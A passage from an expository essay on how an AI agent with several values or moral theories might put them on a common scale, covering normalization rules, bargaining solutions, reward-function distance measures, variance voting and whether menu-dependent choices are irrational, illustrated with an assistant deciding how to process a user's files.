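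Min-max compares how well a value could do with how it would do under an enemy who wants it to do as badly as possible. Mean-max replaces the enemy with a random process. A third rule, which the essay connects with the "mutual worth" bargaining solution, starts from a default outcome. The table applies all three to the user's files, with options equally likely under the random process and "leave them alone" (C) as the default.

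| Who would otherwise be in control | Hours per privacy point, menu A, B, C | Hours per privacy point, D added |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy (min-max) | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| A random process (mean-max) | 2.33 | 0.48 |
| Nobody: the default stands | 5 | 5 |

Adding D makes the privacy advocate willing to give up much more, because an enemy would publish the files and a random process might. But the assistant is choosing between A, B and C, and no enemy is waiting to take over. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* prefers the mean-max rule partly because it is unclear why the worst case should matter, and counting it seems to invite extortion. Measuring from a default removes D's influence altogether, since D is nobody's favourite option. A new option could still change the scale if one of the advocates preferred it to all the existing options.

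The variance rule doesn't fit this interpretation because it squares the scores. This counts against the rule if the aim is to measure how valuable control over the agent is according to each view.

### Bargaining over the options

Economists face a similar problem when they study bargaining between two parties who must agree on an outcome or fall back on a default, and whose gains nobody can compare directly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures each party's gain as a share of the most that party could get without leaving the other worse off than at the default. It then chooses the outcome that makes the smaller share as large as possible.

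Suppose the assistant handles many batches of files like this one, with an advocate for time, an advocate for privacy, and a default of leaving the files alone. The time advocate can save at most 8 hours per batch, by sending half the batches to the contractor and processing the rest in-house, which leaves average privacy at 6, the same as the default. The privacy advocate can gain at most 2 points, by processing every batch in-house. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the assistant sends one batch in ten to the contractor and processes the rest in-house. This saves 6.4 hours per batch and gains 1.6 privacy points, which is 80% of the maximum for each advocate.

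An agent that added the two shares would never use the contractor, since in-house processing gives 75% of the maximum for time and 100% for privacy. So two agents can use the same scale and still act differently. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, would also keep everything in-house. It needs no scale, because multiplying one party's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. But all these methods need a default, and an AI weighing two values may not have an obvious one. Leaving the files alone seems a natural default here only because the user would presumably be content with it.

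The parties must also decide whether to bargain over each decision separately or once over everything the agent will do. Take the two lies from the objection to Lockhart's rule, one that would spare someone a pinprick and one that would save a million lives. Suppose the agent has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in the view that lying is always wrong. If it normalizes each decision separately, it never lies. If it knows it will face both and normalizes once, over policies covering the pair, the lie that saves a million lives takes up nearly all of the utilitarian range, while each lie takes up half of the absolutist range. Lying to save a million lives then gets about 0.4 in favor and 0.3 against, so the agent lies. It still doesn't lie to prevent the pinprick, because that lie gets almost nothing in favor and the same 0.3 against.

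This seems much better than never lying, and it answers the objection that the rule is insensitive to stakes. But the agent has to stick to the bargain. Suppose the pinprick comes first. If the agent declines to lie and then recalculates using only the remaining decision, each view has one unit at stake, the absolutist view wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and a million people die. To avoid this, the agent must keep using a scale that includes the first lie, which it can no longer tell. That is awkward for anyone who justified the scale on the grounds that only outcomes within reach should count.

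### Learned reward functions

The choice between reachable and conceivable outcomes also comes up when researchers check whether an AI has learned the right goals. They want to know how close a reward function learned from human data is to the intended one. A reward function scores transitions, which are steps from one state of the world to another. Comparing the raw scores isn't enough, because doubling every reward changes the scores without changing any decision.

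*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a method for measuring the distance between two reward functions. EPIC first removes any bonuses that never affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two functions over a distribution of transitions and reports the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Since a correlation divides each function by its standard deviation, this is a form of variance normalization. Someone has to choose the distribution of transitions.

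EPIC is designed to remove the bonuses without regard to which transitions are possible. Gleave and colleagues explain why with an example of three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent goes there and nobody notices the mistake. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. A comparison based only on what the agent did in training would have missed the mistake.

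In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) reply that a learned function's scores for impossible transitions mean very little. A home robot never teleports across a room, so the reward its learned function assigns to teleporting is probably arbitrary. Their method, DARD, uses a model of the environment to compare rewards only on transitions that are possible or nearly so.

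"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests EPIC and DARD on a simulated task in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One reward function was correct for every possible transition and returned random noise for impossible ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A policy trained on this function did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, the paper used transitions from random actions to compare a function learned from preferences with one fitted directly to reward values. The function learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC, but the policy trained on it earned 33 points, while the policy trained on the other earned 82. Under DARD, the function that produced the better policy was closer.

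Later work has mostly kept the dependence on the environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes unreachable states before comparing rewards, and proves that its distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimizing one reward function instead of another. It also shows that EPIC gives neither bound under its definition of loss. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates how much restricting the comparison to reachable transitions can matter. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper finds that both EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data cover few of the transitions, and proposes a more reliable method.

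For an AI that learned its values from data, this is a good reason not to scale by every conceivable outcome, because min-max would take its unit from extremes where the learned scores are least reliable. But the scores may also be unreliable for extremes that the agent can reach but has never tried. For example, the assistant can publish the user's files, but its training may have taught it nothing reliable about how bad that would be. DARD also assumes that the environment will work much as it did before deployment. If the agent can later reach more outcomes, Gleave and colleagues' three-state example applies again.

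### What counts as reachable

"Reachable" can mean that the agent is physically able to take an option, knows about it, or has permission to take it. The choice of definition can matter as much as the choice of formula.

If an option counts as reachable whenever it is physically possible, the reachable set is huge. An assistant with internet access could publish the files, but it could also email them to the user's employer or, with the right keystrokes, do far worse things that nobody has thought of. Finding the worst of these is nearly as hopeless as finding the worst conceivable outcome, so Narrow scaling loses its practical advantage. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests looking for a rule that works on a sample of policies, and thinks some form of variance normalization would be best. A sample would give a rough estimate of a typical spread, but it would usually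 miss the worst policy, which min-max requires.

Leicht restricts the set to the options the agent considers. This is workable, but strangely, thinking about threats to privacy can make an assistant less protective of it. Under min-max, a privacy point is worth 2.5 hours if the assistant has never thought of publishing the files. If it then thinks carefully about how the user's privacy could be violated, and thinks of publishing, the point is worth only 0.23 hours and the assistant sends the files to the contractor.

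Counting only permitted options avoids this, as long as the rules forbid publishing. It also gives designers some control over the scale, because they write the rules. But it doesn't follow from the argument about equal say, because that argument concerned what the agent controls, and an agent still controls whether it does something forbidden. It could also be circular. If publication is forbidden because privacy matters so much more than the time saved, someone has already compared the two values, and the assistant could have used that comparison directly. Counting only permitted options can also make agents that seem equally trustworthy act differently. Suppose one assistant has a rule against publishing files, and another has no such rule but would never publish them anyway. Under min-max normalization over permitted options, the first keeps the files in-house and the second sends them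 to the contractor.

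## The case for scaling by what is likely to happen

Under likely-outcome scaling, an assistant that would never publish a user's files handles them the same way as one whose rules forbid publishing them, because a very unlikely outcome has almost no effect on the scale.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argues that real decisions mostly concern small changes from the current situation, so it makes sense to compare values by what is at stake in those changes. Someone replied that two values that are very similar overall can differ sharply near the current situation, and would then get very different weights.

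Likely-outcome scaling also changes gradually as an outcome becomes more probable, whereas under min-max normalization the scale for privacy jumps as soon as publication becomes possible. An outcome with a small probability p that lies a distance d below the average of the others adds about p × d to the mean-max scale and about p × d² to the variance. For publishing the files, d is 42 points, so publication doubles the mean-max scale for privacy when its probability reaches about 5% and doubles the standard deviation at about 0.5%.

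These formulas also show that the protection is limited. A one-in-a-million outcome starts to dominate the standard deviation once its distance from the mean of the other outcomes is more than a thousand times their standard deviation. Moral views that count lives can easily include outcomes that extreme, which is why Sophie's utilitarian scale stayed so large.

### A random policy as the baseline

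Mean-max normalization scales each value by the gap between what a random policy and the best policy would achieve. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a companion essay, interprets this gap as the most an agent would give up, in units of its own value function, to learn what that function is. Without that knowledge, the agent could only act at random.

A drawback is that the rule treats mirror-image views very differently. Suppose an agent has a hundred equally probable options, and two views both score 99 of them at 0. The first view regards the last option as an atrocity and scores it at −1, while the second regards it as a triumph and scores it at 1. The rule divides each view's scores by the gap between their mean and maximum, which is 0.01 for the first view and 0.99 for the second. The atrocity then counts for 100 units and the triumph for about 1, so the agent will refuse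 the last option unless its credence in the second view is above 99%. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects mean-max because of this asymmetry. Variance normalization gives the two views the same scale, so the agent follows the more credible one.

It is also unclear what "random" means. An assistant that pressed random keys would almost never publish or process the files. One that picked at random from a list of four named actions would publish them a quarter of the time. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests that the probabilities might depend on each policy's complexity. But publishing the files may take a single command while encrypting them takes many, so that approach could make the worst option one of the more probable.

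### The random dictator

A commenter on the same essay proposes a more sensible baseline than the mean. The agent calculates how well each value would be satisfied, on average, if it picked one of the values at random and followed the best policy by that value. In voting theory, this procedure is called a random dictator. The agent would use this procedure only to calculate the baseline.

For the user's files, the contractor is the best option for time, with 10 hours and 4 privacy points, and in-house processing is the best for privacy, with 6 hours and 8 points. If the values have equal weights, the baseline is 8 hours and 6 points. Each value's maximum is 2 units above its baseline, so a privacy point is worth one hour and the two options tie. Making publication available doesn't change this result, because publication is best for neither value, and listing an option twice doesn't change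 it either.

This baseline counts the weights twice. Suppose time has a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1. The random dictator now usually picks the contractor, so the baseline is 9.6 hours and 4.4 points. Time is only 0.4 hours short of its maximum, while privacy is 3.6 points short. Dividing by these gaps favours time by 9 to 1, and the weights favour it by 9 to 1 again. The four extra hours the contractor saves therefore count 81 times as much as the four privacy points it loses. If the assistant found a way to save 9.8 hours while keeping 7 privacy points, it would still choose the contractor, giving up 3 points of privacy to save another 12 minutes.

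Ecoffet and Lehman consider letting a random dictator make the decision itself, but reject this for two reasons. If one theory scores three options at 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them at 100, 99 and 0, a random dictator never picks the middle option, although that option almost completely satisfies both theories. When the random dictator only sets the baseline for the scale, the middle option wins easily. They also worry that an agent that drew a new dictator at every step would eventually do something terrible, such as shutting down the internet forever, because a theory with 0.1% credence favours it.

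### Giving every value the same dollar

The proposal to give a dollar the same value on every theory was another attempt to keep the scale close to ordinary decisions. Its proposer later noticed a feedback problem. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a theory's projects does less good than the one before. If the agent spends less on that theory, the next dollar would do more good by the theory's standards. But the rule holds the value of a dollar constant, so it shrinks the theory's scale to compensate. The theory then gets less weight, and the agent spends even less on it.

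Suppose an agent divides $100 between two theories with credences of 60% and 40%, and each theory values money at the logarithm of the amount spent on it. The agent starts with an even split and first optimizes to $60 and $40, which seems reasonable. An extra dollar is now worth about 1/60 of a unit on the first theory and 1/40 on the second, so the agent rescales the theories to make an extra dollar count equally on both, and moves to $69 and $31. The next round gives $77 and $23. After ten rounds the second theory has less than $2, although the agent's credence in it is still 40%.

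The commenter had thought that a theory would gain weight as it became worse off, and called this mistake a "sign error". They still consider the dollar rule sane for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

### Why variance normalization squares the gaps

The voting-power argument for variance normalization compares how much different theories gain from a tiny increase in credence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that a theory's expected gain is proportional to its variance. A little extra credence changes the choice between two options only if they were nearly tied. The chance that it does so is proportional to the gap between the two options' values on that theory, because a bigger gap can overturn a bigger lead. If the choice does change, the theory gains an amount equal to the gap. The expected gain is therefore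 proportional to the gap squared, and averaging the squared gaps over pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance.

If we count the chance of changing the decision but not the size of the improvement, the same proof leads to the mean absolute difference, the average gap between two options drawn at random. The paper argues for variance instead because more is at stake for a theory in some decisions than in others.

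The proof weights each option by the probability that it will be available to the agent, not the probability that the agent will choose it. If publishing is available every day, it fully affects the scale, even if everyone is certain that the assistant won't publish. So the formal argument for variance doesn't obviously support ignoring options that are available but will never be chosen.

However, the proof of this result assumes that, before anyone knows the agent's credences, every option on a menu is equally likely to turn out best. This is false for publishing the files, which neither time nor privacy favours. A little more credence in privacy would never change whether the assistant publishes, because it was never close to publishing. If the agent used this knowledge, pairs that include publication would count for almost nothing. That seems the better way to apply the argument to an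 agent that knows its own values.

### Copies and irrelevant details

In the four-option example from MacAskill and colleagues, the two variances rise from 54 each to 59.2 and 66.2 when the agent notices a second way to carry out the last option. Even a change this small can reverse a close decision. The totals below are for an agent with 39% credence in the first theory and 61% in the second.

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Total with D counted once | Total with D counted twice |
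|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 1.79 | 1.66 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 22 | 1.83 | 1.65 |

The agent would choose D, but switches to A on discovering that there are two ways to do D.

A measure over the options, which gives each one a size, prevents this switch. The interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* gives the example of drinking tea tomorrow, which takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3pm because it includes that possibility and many others. If A, B, C and D each have a size of one quarter, the agent chooses D no matter how many versions of D there are.

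But the agent must first set the original sizes, and a measure doesn't determine which division of the options to start from. Suppose the agent first divides its options into "do D" and "don't do D", gives each half the total, and then splits the second half equally among A, B and C. The variances are now 58.2 and 68, and the agent chooses A.

Irrelevant details cause a similar problem when the options are policies, as with the two colours of ink that made an hour count for 41% more. With n equally likely shades, a policy's expected score is an average of n independent choices, so its standard deviation falls by a factor of √n, and a hundred shades would make an hour count ten times as much. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives other examples, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected.

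The table compares four rules on these points. In the two middle columns, each policy or option counts equally. The last column gives, for the example of the user's files, the probability of publication above which the assistant switches from in-house processing to the contractor.

| Rule | Unaffected by copies? | Unaffected by irrelevant details? | Probability of publication that changes the choice |
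|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Any above zero |
| Mean-max | No | Yes | 7% |
| Mean absolute difference | No | No | 3.5% |
| Variance | No | No | 0.8% |

Min-max does best in the middle columns and worst in the last one because it ignores probabilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* accepts that failing the copying test matters less if the agent has a measure. Calculating the variance within each situation and then averaging over situations fixes the problem with irrelevant details, because splitting a situation by ink colour leaves that average unchanged.

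### Trolleys and doomsday

Ecoffet and Lehman use an average of this kind in their reinforcement learning agent. For each theory i, they calculate

sᵢ² = average over situations x of [ (1/k) · Σ (Qᵢ(x, a) − mean Qᵢ(x))² ]

where the sum runs over the k actions a that the agent can take. Qᵢ(x, a) is the total score on theory i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and then follows its current policy. The average weights situations by how often the agent meets them under that policy. The agent divides by sᵢ and weights by credence as usual. Ecoffet and Lehman call this variance voting.

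They compare it with Nash voting, in which each theory is a simulated player with a limited budget of votes. Each player can cast votes for or against any action, and learns to get the best result for its own theory. The agent multiplies each player's votes by its credence in that player's theory and takes the action with the most support.

In their basic trolley problem, diverting the trolley harms one person and doing nothing harms X people, where X varies between 1 and 10. The utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting and −X for doing nothing, and the rule-based scores are −1 and 0. The doomsday action has a utilitarian score of −300 and a rule-based score of −10. The real grid worlds involve several moves, but a single choice is enough to show the pattern. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley in this single-choice version.

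| People on the main track | Variance voting | Variance voting with doomsday available | Nash voting, with or without doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% | 50% |

Variance voting is sensitive to stakes, since it takes less credence in utilitarianism to justify saving ten people than two. It has this sensitivity because its scale is an average over many trolley problems, and normalizing each decision separately would remove it. Under Nash voting, both players use their whole voting budgets on a single trolley problem, so the theory with more credence wins regardless of the number of people. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, the players learned to keep some votes for the second, and Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

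Nash voting also rarely chooses compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing, the rule-based theory favours doing nothing, and diverting is a tolerable second choice for both. Variance voting chose to divert when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. Nash voting essentially never did, though it sometimes compromised if the players had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

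The doomsday action, however, affects only variance voting. In the simplified version, it multiplies the utilitarian scale by 54 and the rule-based scale by 9, so the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley loses most of its weight. Under Nash voting, a player has no reason to use votes against an action that nobody supports.

Deleting dominated options before calculating the scale works for doomsday, but Ecoffet and Lehman explain why it isn't a general solution. If the agent gives even a tiny credence to a third theory that favours doomsday, the action is no longer dominated, so it stays in the calculation and distorts the scale as much as before.

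The random dictator baseline handles this case better, because it weights each option by the credence in the theories that favour it. Suppose ten people are on the track, the third theory has 0.1% credence, and the other two share the rest equally. Doomsday then increases the utilitarian scale by about 6%. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) reaches a related conclusion about the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many others it beats. Nehring finds the rule implausibly sensitive to copies and to options that everyone considers inferior, and repairs it by letting each option's weight depend on people's preferences.

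Ecoffet and Lehman suggest counting only the actions the agent's policy takes, but leave this to future work. Counting this way would need a different formula, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation has no variance there.

Some later work on moral agents avoids a common scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority, so that any improvement on a higher-ranked theory outweighs every improvement on a lower-ranked one. Without a common scale, doomsday cannot distort the comparison, but theories with equal rank still need some other method. A fixed ranking is also hard to defend, because the relative importance of moral considerations can reverse from one situation to another. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier design. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise,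 but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

Adjusting the credences to suit the context, as Szabo and Modgil do, allows such reversals but has a different drawback. They prove that a broad class of these methods can choose one option even when another ranks higher under every theory. Suppose two options score 5 and 6 under one theory, and 1 and 2 under another. The second option scores higher under both. But if the context gives all the weight to the first theory when scoring the first option, and to the second theory when scoring the second, the first option wins by 5 to 2. Variance voting can't do this, because it applies the same multipliers to every option.

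### Whose probabilities count

An agent that scales by likely outcomes has to decide which probabilities to use. If it uses its current beliefs, the scale changes whenever it learns something. Suppose news about a faulty filter raises the assistant's probability of publication from 0.1% to 1%. Under variance normalization, that is enough to make the assistant switch to the contractor, even though the news had nothing to do with how bad it would be for the contractor to see the files.

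*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* warns that this can lead an agent to make choices it expects to regret. If the assistant expected the news about the filter, it could sign a contract for in-house processing today, knowing it would wish tomorrow that it hadn't. In the paper, MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer to average the variance over all the menus the agent might face, weighted by its "fundamental prior", the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. This is a Broad account, whereas MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour a Narrow one in their book with Bykvist.

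A fundamental prior never changes, so neither does the scale. This is in effect fixed scaling, with exchange rates set by a probability distribution instead of by a list of outcomes or a direct judgement. It also loses much of what made likely-outcome scaling attractive. Before seeing any evidence, an assistant wouldn't know that it would spend its time on office files, and would have to give some probability to running a power station or commanding an army. The extremes of those situations would affect how much it valued a user's privacy.

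Ecoffet and Lehman's agent bases its scale on the situations it meets. This keeps the scale relevant but makes it circular, because the policy determines which situations the agent meets, those situations determine the scale, and the scale determines the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which this process never settles. Two theories with equal credence disagree about a first choice, and each has 100 points at stake in it. If the agent follows the first theory, it faces a second choice in which that theory has 20 points at stake and the other has 4. If it follows the second theory, the numbers are reversed.

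Suppose the agent chooses what the first theory prefers. Averaged over both choices, that theory's variance is 1300 and the other's is 1252. The first theory therefore has the larger scale and slightly less influence, so the agent changes its first choice to suit the other theory. Now the other theory has the larger variance, and the agent changes back. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that choosing each way half the time would be stable, and they propose a training method that they expect would find such policies. In their experiments, the variances stabilized.

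Circular scales can also lock in whatever the agent is already doing. The commenter who proposed the dollar rule also suggested dividing each value by the gap between its highest achievable level and its actual level. If the assistant always uses the contractor, time is already at its maximum of 10 hours. The gap is zero, so time gets unlimited weight and the assistant keeps using the contractor. If it always processes files in-house, privacy is at its maximum and gets unlimited weight, so the assistant keeps processing them in-house.

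If the agent instead divides each value by how much it has gained over a default, the feedback works in the opposite direction. A value that has gained little gets a small scale and a large weight, so the agent does more for it. Suppose the default is to leave the files alone, and the assistant splits the work so that it saves 7.9 hours but gains only 0.05 privacy points. A privacy point is then worth 158 hours, so the assistant moves the work in-house. That saves 6 hours and gains 2 points, which makes a point worth 3 hours. In-house processing is still the better choice at that rate, and the assistant stays with it. This choice is the Nash bargaining solution from the earlier example.

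A designer can also avoid this circularity by measuring the variances once and then freezing them. As Ecoffet and Lehman note, the agent then maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, and their learning method converges. But the frozen variances reflect the situations in which the designer measured them. If the assistant later moves from office files to medical records, it will still trade time against privacy at the rate set for office files.

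## Is it irrational for a third option to change the choice between two others?

Once a designer makes the scale permanent, adding an option can no longer change how the agent chooses between two others. Many economists and philosophers consider this consistency a minimum requirement of rational choice. If they are right, an agent that sets its scale by the available options is irrational, even if the method has other advantages. But people violate the requirement in everyday life, sometimes for good reasons, so the question is whether a change of scale is one of those reasons.

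### Changing the menu and changing the preferences

MacAskill and colleagues define contraction consistency roughly as the requirement that removing options that aren't among the best on a menu must not change which options are best. Economists often use a closely related condition, Chernoff's condition, which requires that someone who would choose an option from a menu still be willing to choose it when other options are removed. The two conditions are equivalent when every menu has a single best option.

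An agent that maximizes one fixed function satisfies both. The function gives each option a total that doesn't depend on what else is available, so if B has the highest total of four options, it also has the highest total of any two or three that include it. This argument fails when the agent divides each value by a quantity calculated from the menu, because the function it maximizes can then change with the menu. That is how adding the option to publish a user's files could switch the assistant's choice from in-house processing to the contractor.

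People often confuse contraction consistency with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Contraction consistency applies when the menu changes but preferences don't, whereas Arrow's condition applies when preferences change over a fixed menu. Under Arrow's condition, if some voters change their minds only about C, society's ranking of A against B must stay the same.

Arrow's theorem concerns methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one complete, transitive ranking. If a method works for any combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options using only how individuals rank that pair, then one person always gets their way. MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories can be treated as voters, weighted by the agent's credence in each, so an agent with several values faces much the same problem.

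The theorem assumes that the method uses only rankings. Numerical scores without a common unit don't help, because they don't show whether a gain in one value outweighs a loss in another. A fixed exchange rate makes that comparison possible. If a privacy point is worth 1.5 hours, the assistant can weigh four points against four hours without looking at any other option. A menu-based scale also allows the comparison, but the result then depends on the other options, which Arrow's condition forbids.

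Giving up contraction consistency isn't enough to escape the theorem. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, proves an extension that requires no consistency among society's choices.

### When an unchosen option matters

Sen's broader claim is that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing about their goals, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu discuss two of his examples in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009).

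A party guest is offered a tray of several pears and one apple. The guest takes a pear, because it is rude to take the only fruit of its kind, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. In another example, a man asks a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she accepts. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she decides to go home. The guest and the woman both violate Chernoff's condition, but neither seems irrational.

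Their reasons are different. For the guest, the menu changes what the act is. Taking the same apple is rude if it is the only one, but not if there are two. The woman cares what sort of person she has coffee with, and the menu gives her information about that. She would have reacted the same way if a friend had told her about the marijuana. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the guest's case "menu-dependent criteria" and the woman's "menu-dependent information".

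Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an older example of an added option that tells the chooser something about the others. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish instead of steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frog's legs and snails. In the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes, and a bad restaurant would ruin a steak.

How a menu came about can also change what an act means. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a reader who buys the government's newspaper when several are on sale. The government then bans every paper except its own and one that supports it, and the reader stops buying newspapers because buying the official one would now mean going along with the ban.

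Some behaviour fits either category. Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu have studied people who always choose the middle option. Suppose a voter does this with five candidates arranged from left to right, and picks the third. If the two furthest to the left withdraw, the third candidate is now the leftmost of three, and the voter switches to the fourth. A voter who simply likes to stand in the middle has a reason to switch, because the fourth candidate is now in the middle. A voter who wants moderate policies, and who was using the field as evidence of who is moderate, doesn't have this reason, because they still know where the two who withdrew stood and that evidence still favours the third candidate.

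### Redescribing the options

One response to these examples is that nobody in them has chosen inconsistently, because the options changed. Taking the only apple on a tray and taking one of two apples could count as different options, in which case the guest never reversed a choice.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if we redescribe the options this way for every menu, no option ever appears on two menus. No menu is then part of another, so violating Chernoff's condition is logically impossible. This excuses the polite guest, but it also excuses a guest who takes apples only from trays with a prime number of pears. Redescription therefore doesn't answer Sen, because the consistency conditions no longer constrain choice.

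Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a more selective rule, under which choosing an item from one menu counts as the same option as choosing it from another if the two choices match in every feature the agent cares about. For the polite guest, taking one of two apples is the same as taking one of three, but taking the only apple is different. The condition now rules out some choices again, such as taking an apple when there are three apples and a pear when there are two. But describing the options this way requires knowing what the guest cares about, and they conclude that Sen's point stands.

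An agent might still claim to care about which options are available. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, responds by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome, and it is reasonable to care about being a coward. On Gustafsson's view, this difference in cowardice justifies counting staying at home as two different outcomes, while the difference in alternatives alone does not.

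### Is a new scale a good reason?

The option of publishing the user's files doesn't seem to fit either category. The assistant already knows how many hours the contractor would save and how much privacy the user would lose, so it learns nothing from the option. If the option did reveal something, such as lax security, that should change the contractor's privacy score and not the scale, and would presumably count against sending the files out. The option also doesn't change what the act is. The same contractor sees the same files, and it is hard to see why the user should mind this less because the assistant could have published them.

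The closest precedent for a reversal of this kind is another example from Luce and Raiffa, in which an arbitrator divides gains between two people so that each falls equally short of the most they could have got. Suppose there are 10 units to divide between Ann and Bob. Each gets 5 and falls short by 5. Now suppose Ann can get at most 5. An even split is still possible, but it would give Ann her maximum and leave Bob 5 short. The arbitrator instead gives Ann 2.5 and Bob 7.5, so that each falls short by 2.5. Removing divisions that the arbitrator had already rejected changes the result, but the idea that disappointment should be shared is at least an intelligible reason for the change.

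This reason applies less clearly to time and privacy, which can't be disappointed, although they may stand for people who can. Even if it does apply, it wouldn't support the assistant's reversal. The arbitrator measures how far each party falls short of the best it could get. Publishing the files is best for neither value, so adding that option doesn't change the shortfalls of the other two and gives the arbitrator no reason to switch to the contractor.

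A new option might justify a reversal if one of the values favoured it. Suppose that publishing the files would save 14 hours, more than any other option, and the assistant rejects it for the sake of privacy. Someone could argue that the assistant has given up a large time saving and should choose the contractor to compensate. Under min-max normalization a privacy point would be worth 14/44, or about 0.32 hours, and the assistant would choose the contractor. But in the original example publishing saves no time, so rejecting it leaves no loss of time to compensate for. Min-max normalization gives time the same benefit in both cases. The doomsday action in Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley experiments raises the same difficulty, since neither theory ever favoured it.

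The remaining defence, based on incomparability, may show that the assistant made no mistake, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to switch. If both choices were acceptable before publishing became possible, presumably both still are, and the assistant could have stayed with in-house processing. The case for switching depends on the idea that each value should have equal influence, and in particular on measuring that influence separately for each set of options.

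### The Hiring Decision

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their preferred methods violate contraction consistency. In their example, a manager named Jason has three applicants for a job. Applicant A is a single mother with no other options for work. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with the best qualifications. C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason divides his credence among three moral views, each of which only ranks the applicants.

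| View | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory: hiring A is compassionate | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism: hire on qualifications | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism: maximize the benefit to society | 40% | C, A, B |

They use the Borda rule, which gives each applicant one point for every applicant ranked below them, and weight each view's points by Jason's credence in that view. With credences in percentage points, C scores 110, A scores 100 and B scores 90, so Jason hires C. If A withdraws, B scores 60 and C scores 40, so he hires B, even though no view's ranking of B and C has changed.

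Other rules share this problem with the Borda rule. Suppose that whenever there are only two applicants, Jason chooses the one favoured by views with more than half of his credence. He then prefers A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 60 to 40, and C to A by 70 to 30. Whoever he would hire from all three, he would change his mind if a particular one of the rejected applicants withdrew. Min-max and variance normalization lead to the same two-way choices if he applies them separately to each menu and gives the two applicants equal size, because the difference in value between the two applicants is then equally large on every view.

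Unlike the option of publishing the files, applicant A arguably gives Jason some evidence about how far apart B and C are on each view, which his information had left out. Consequentialism ranks A between C and B, while the other two views rank B and C next to each other. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the difference between B and C is larger on the consequentialist view.

But Jason still has this evidence after A withdraws, so if it was good enough to favour C before, it should still favour C. That supports a Broad version of the Borda rule, which keeps using the scores from a fixed list of applicants. C then beats B by 110 to 90 whether or not A is available, and contraction consistency holds.

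The Broad version still violates Arrow's condition. If A moved to the bottom of consequentialism's ranking, B would beat C by 130 to 110, even though every view would still rank B and C in the same order. Keeping the reference set fixed makes choices consistent across menus, but how the agent's views rank A still affects how it compares B with C.

MacAskill and colleagues say it would be reasonable to prefer a Broad account because of cases like this. They tentatively stay with a Narrow account because they think Broad accounts have worse problems and they find two common arguments for contraction consistency unconvincing here.

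One of these arguments concerns tactical voting. If the three views were voters, the virtue theorist could pretend to rank the applicants B, A, C. The scores would become 120 for B, 110 for C and 70 for A, and B would get the job instead of C, whom virtue theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings. Jason knows what each theory implies, so he could only deceive himself. This reply seems right for one agent's moral uncertainty, but it doesn't cover an AI that combines preferences reported by several people.

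### Money pumps

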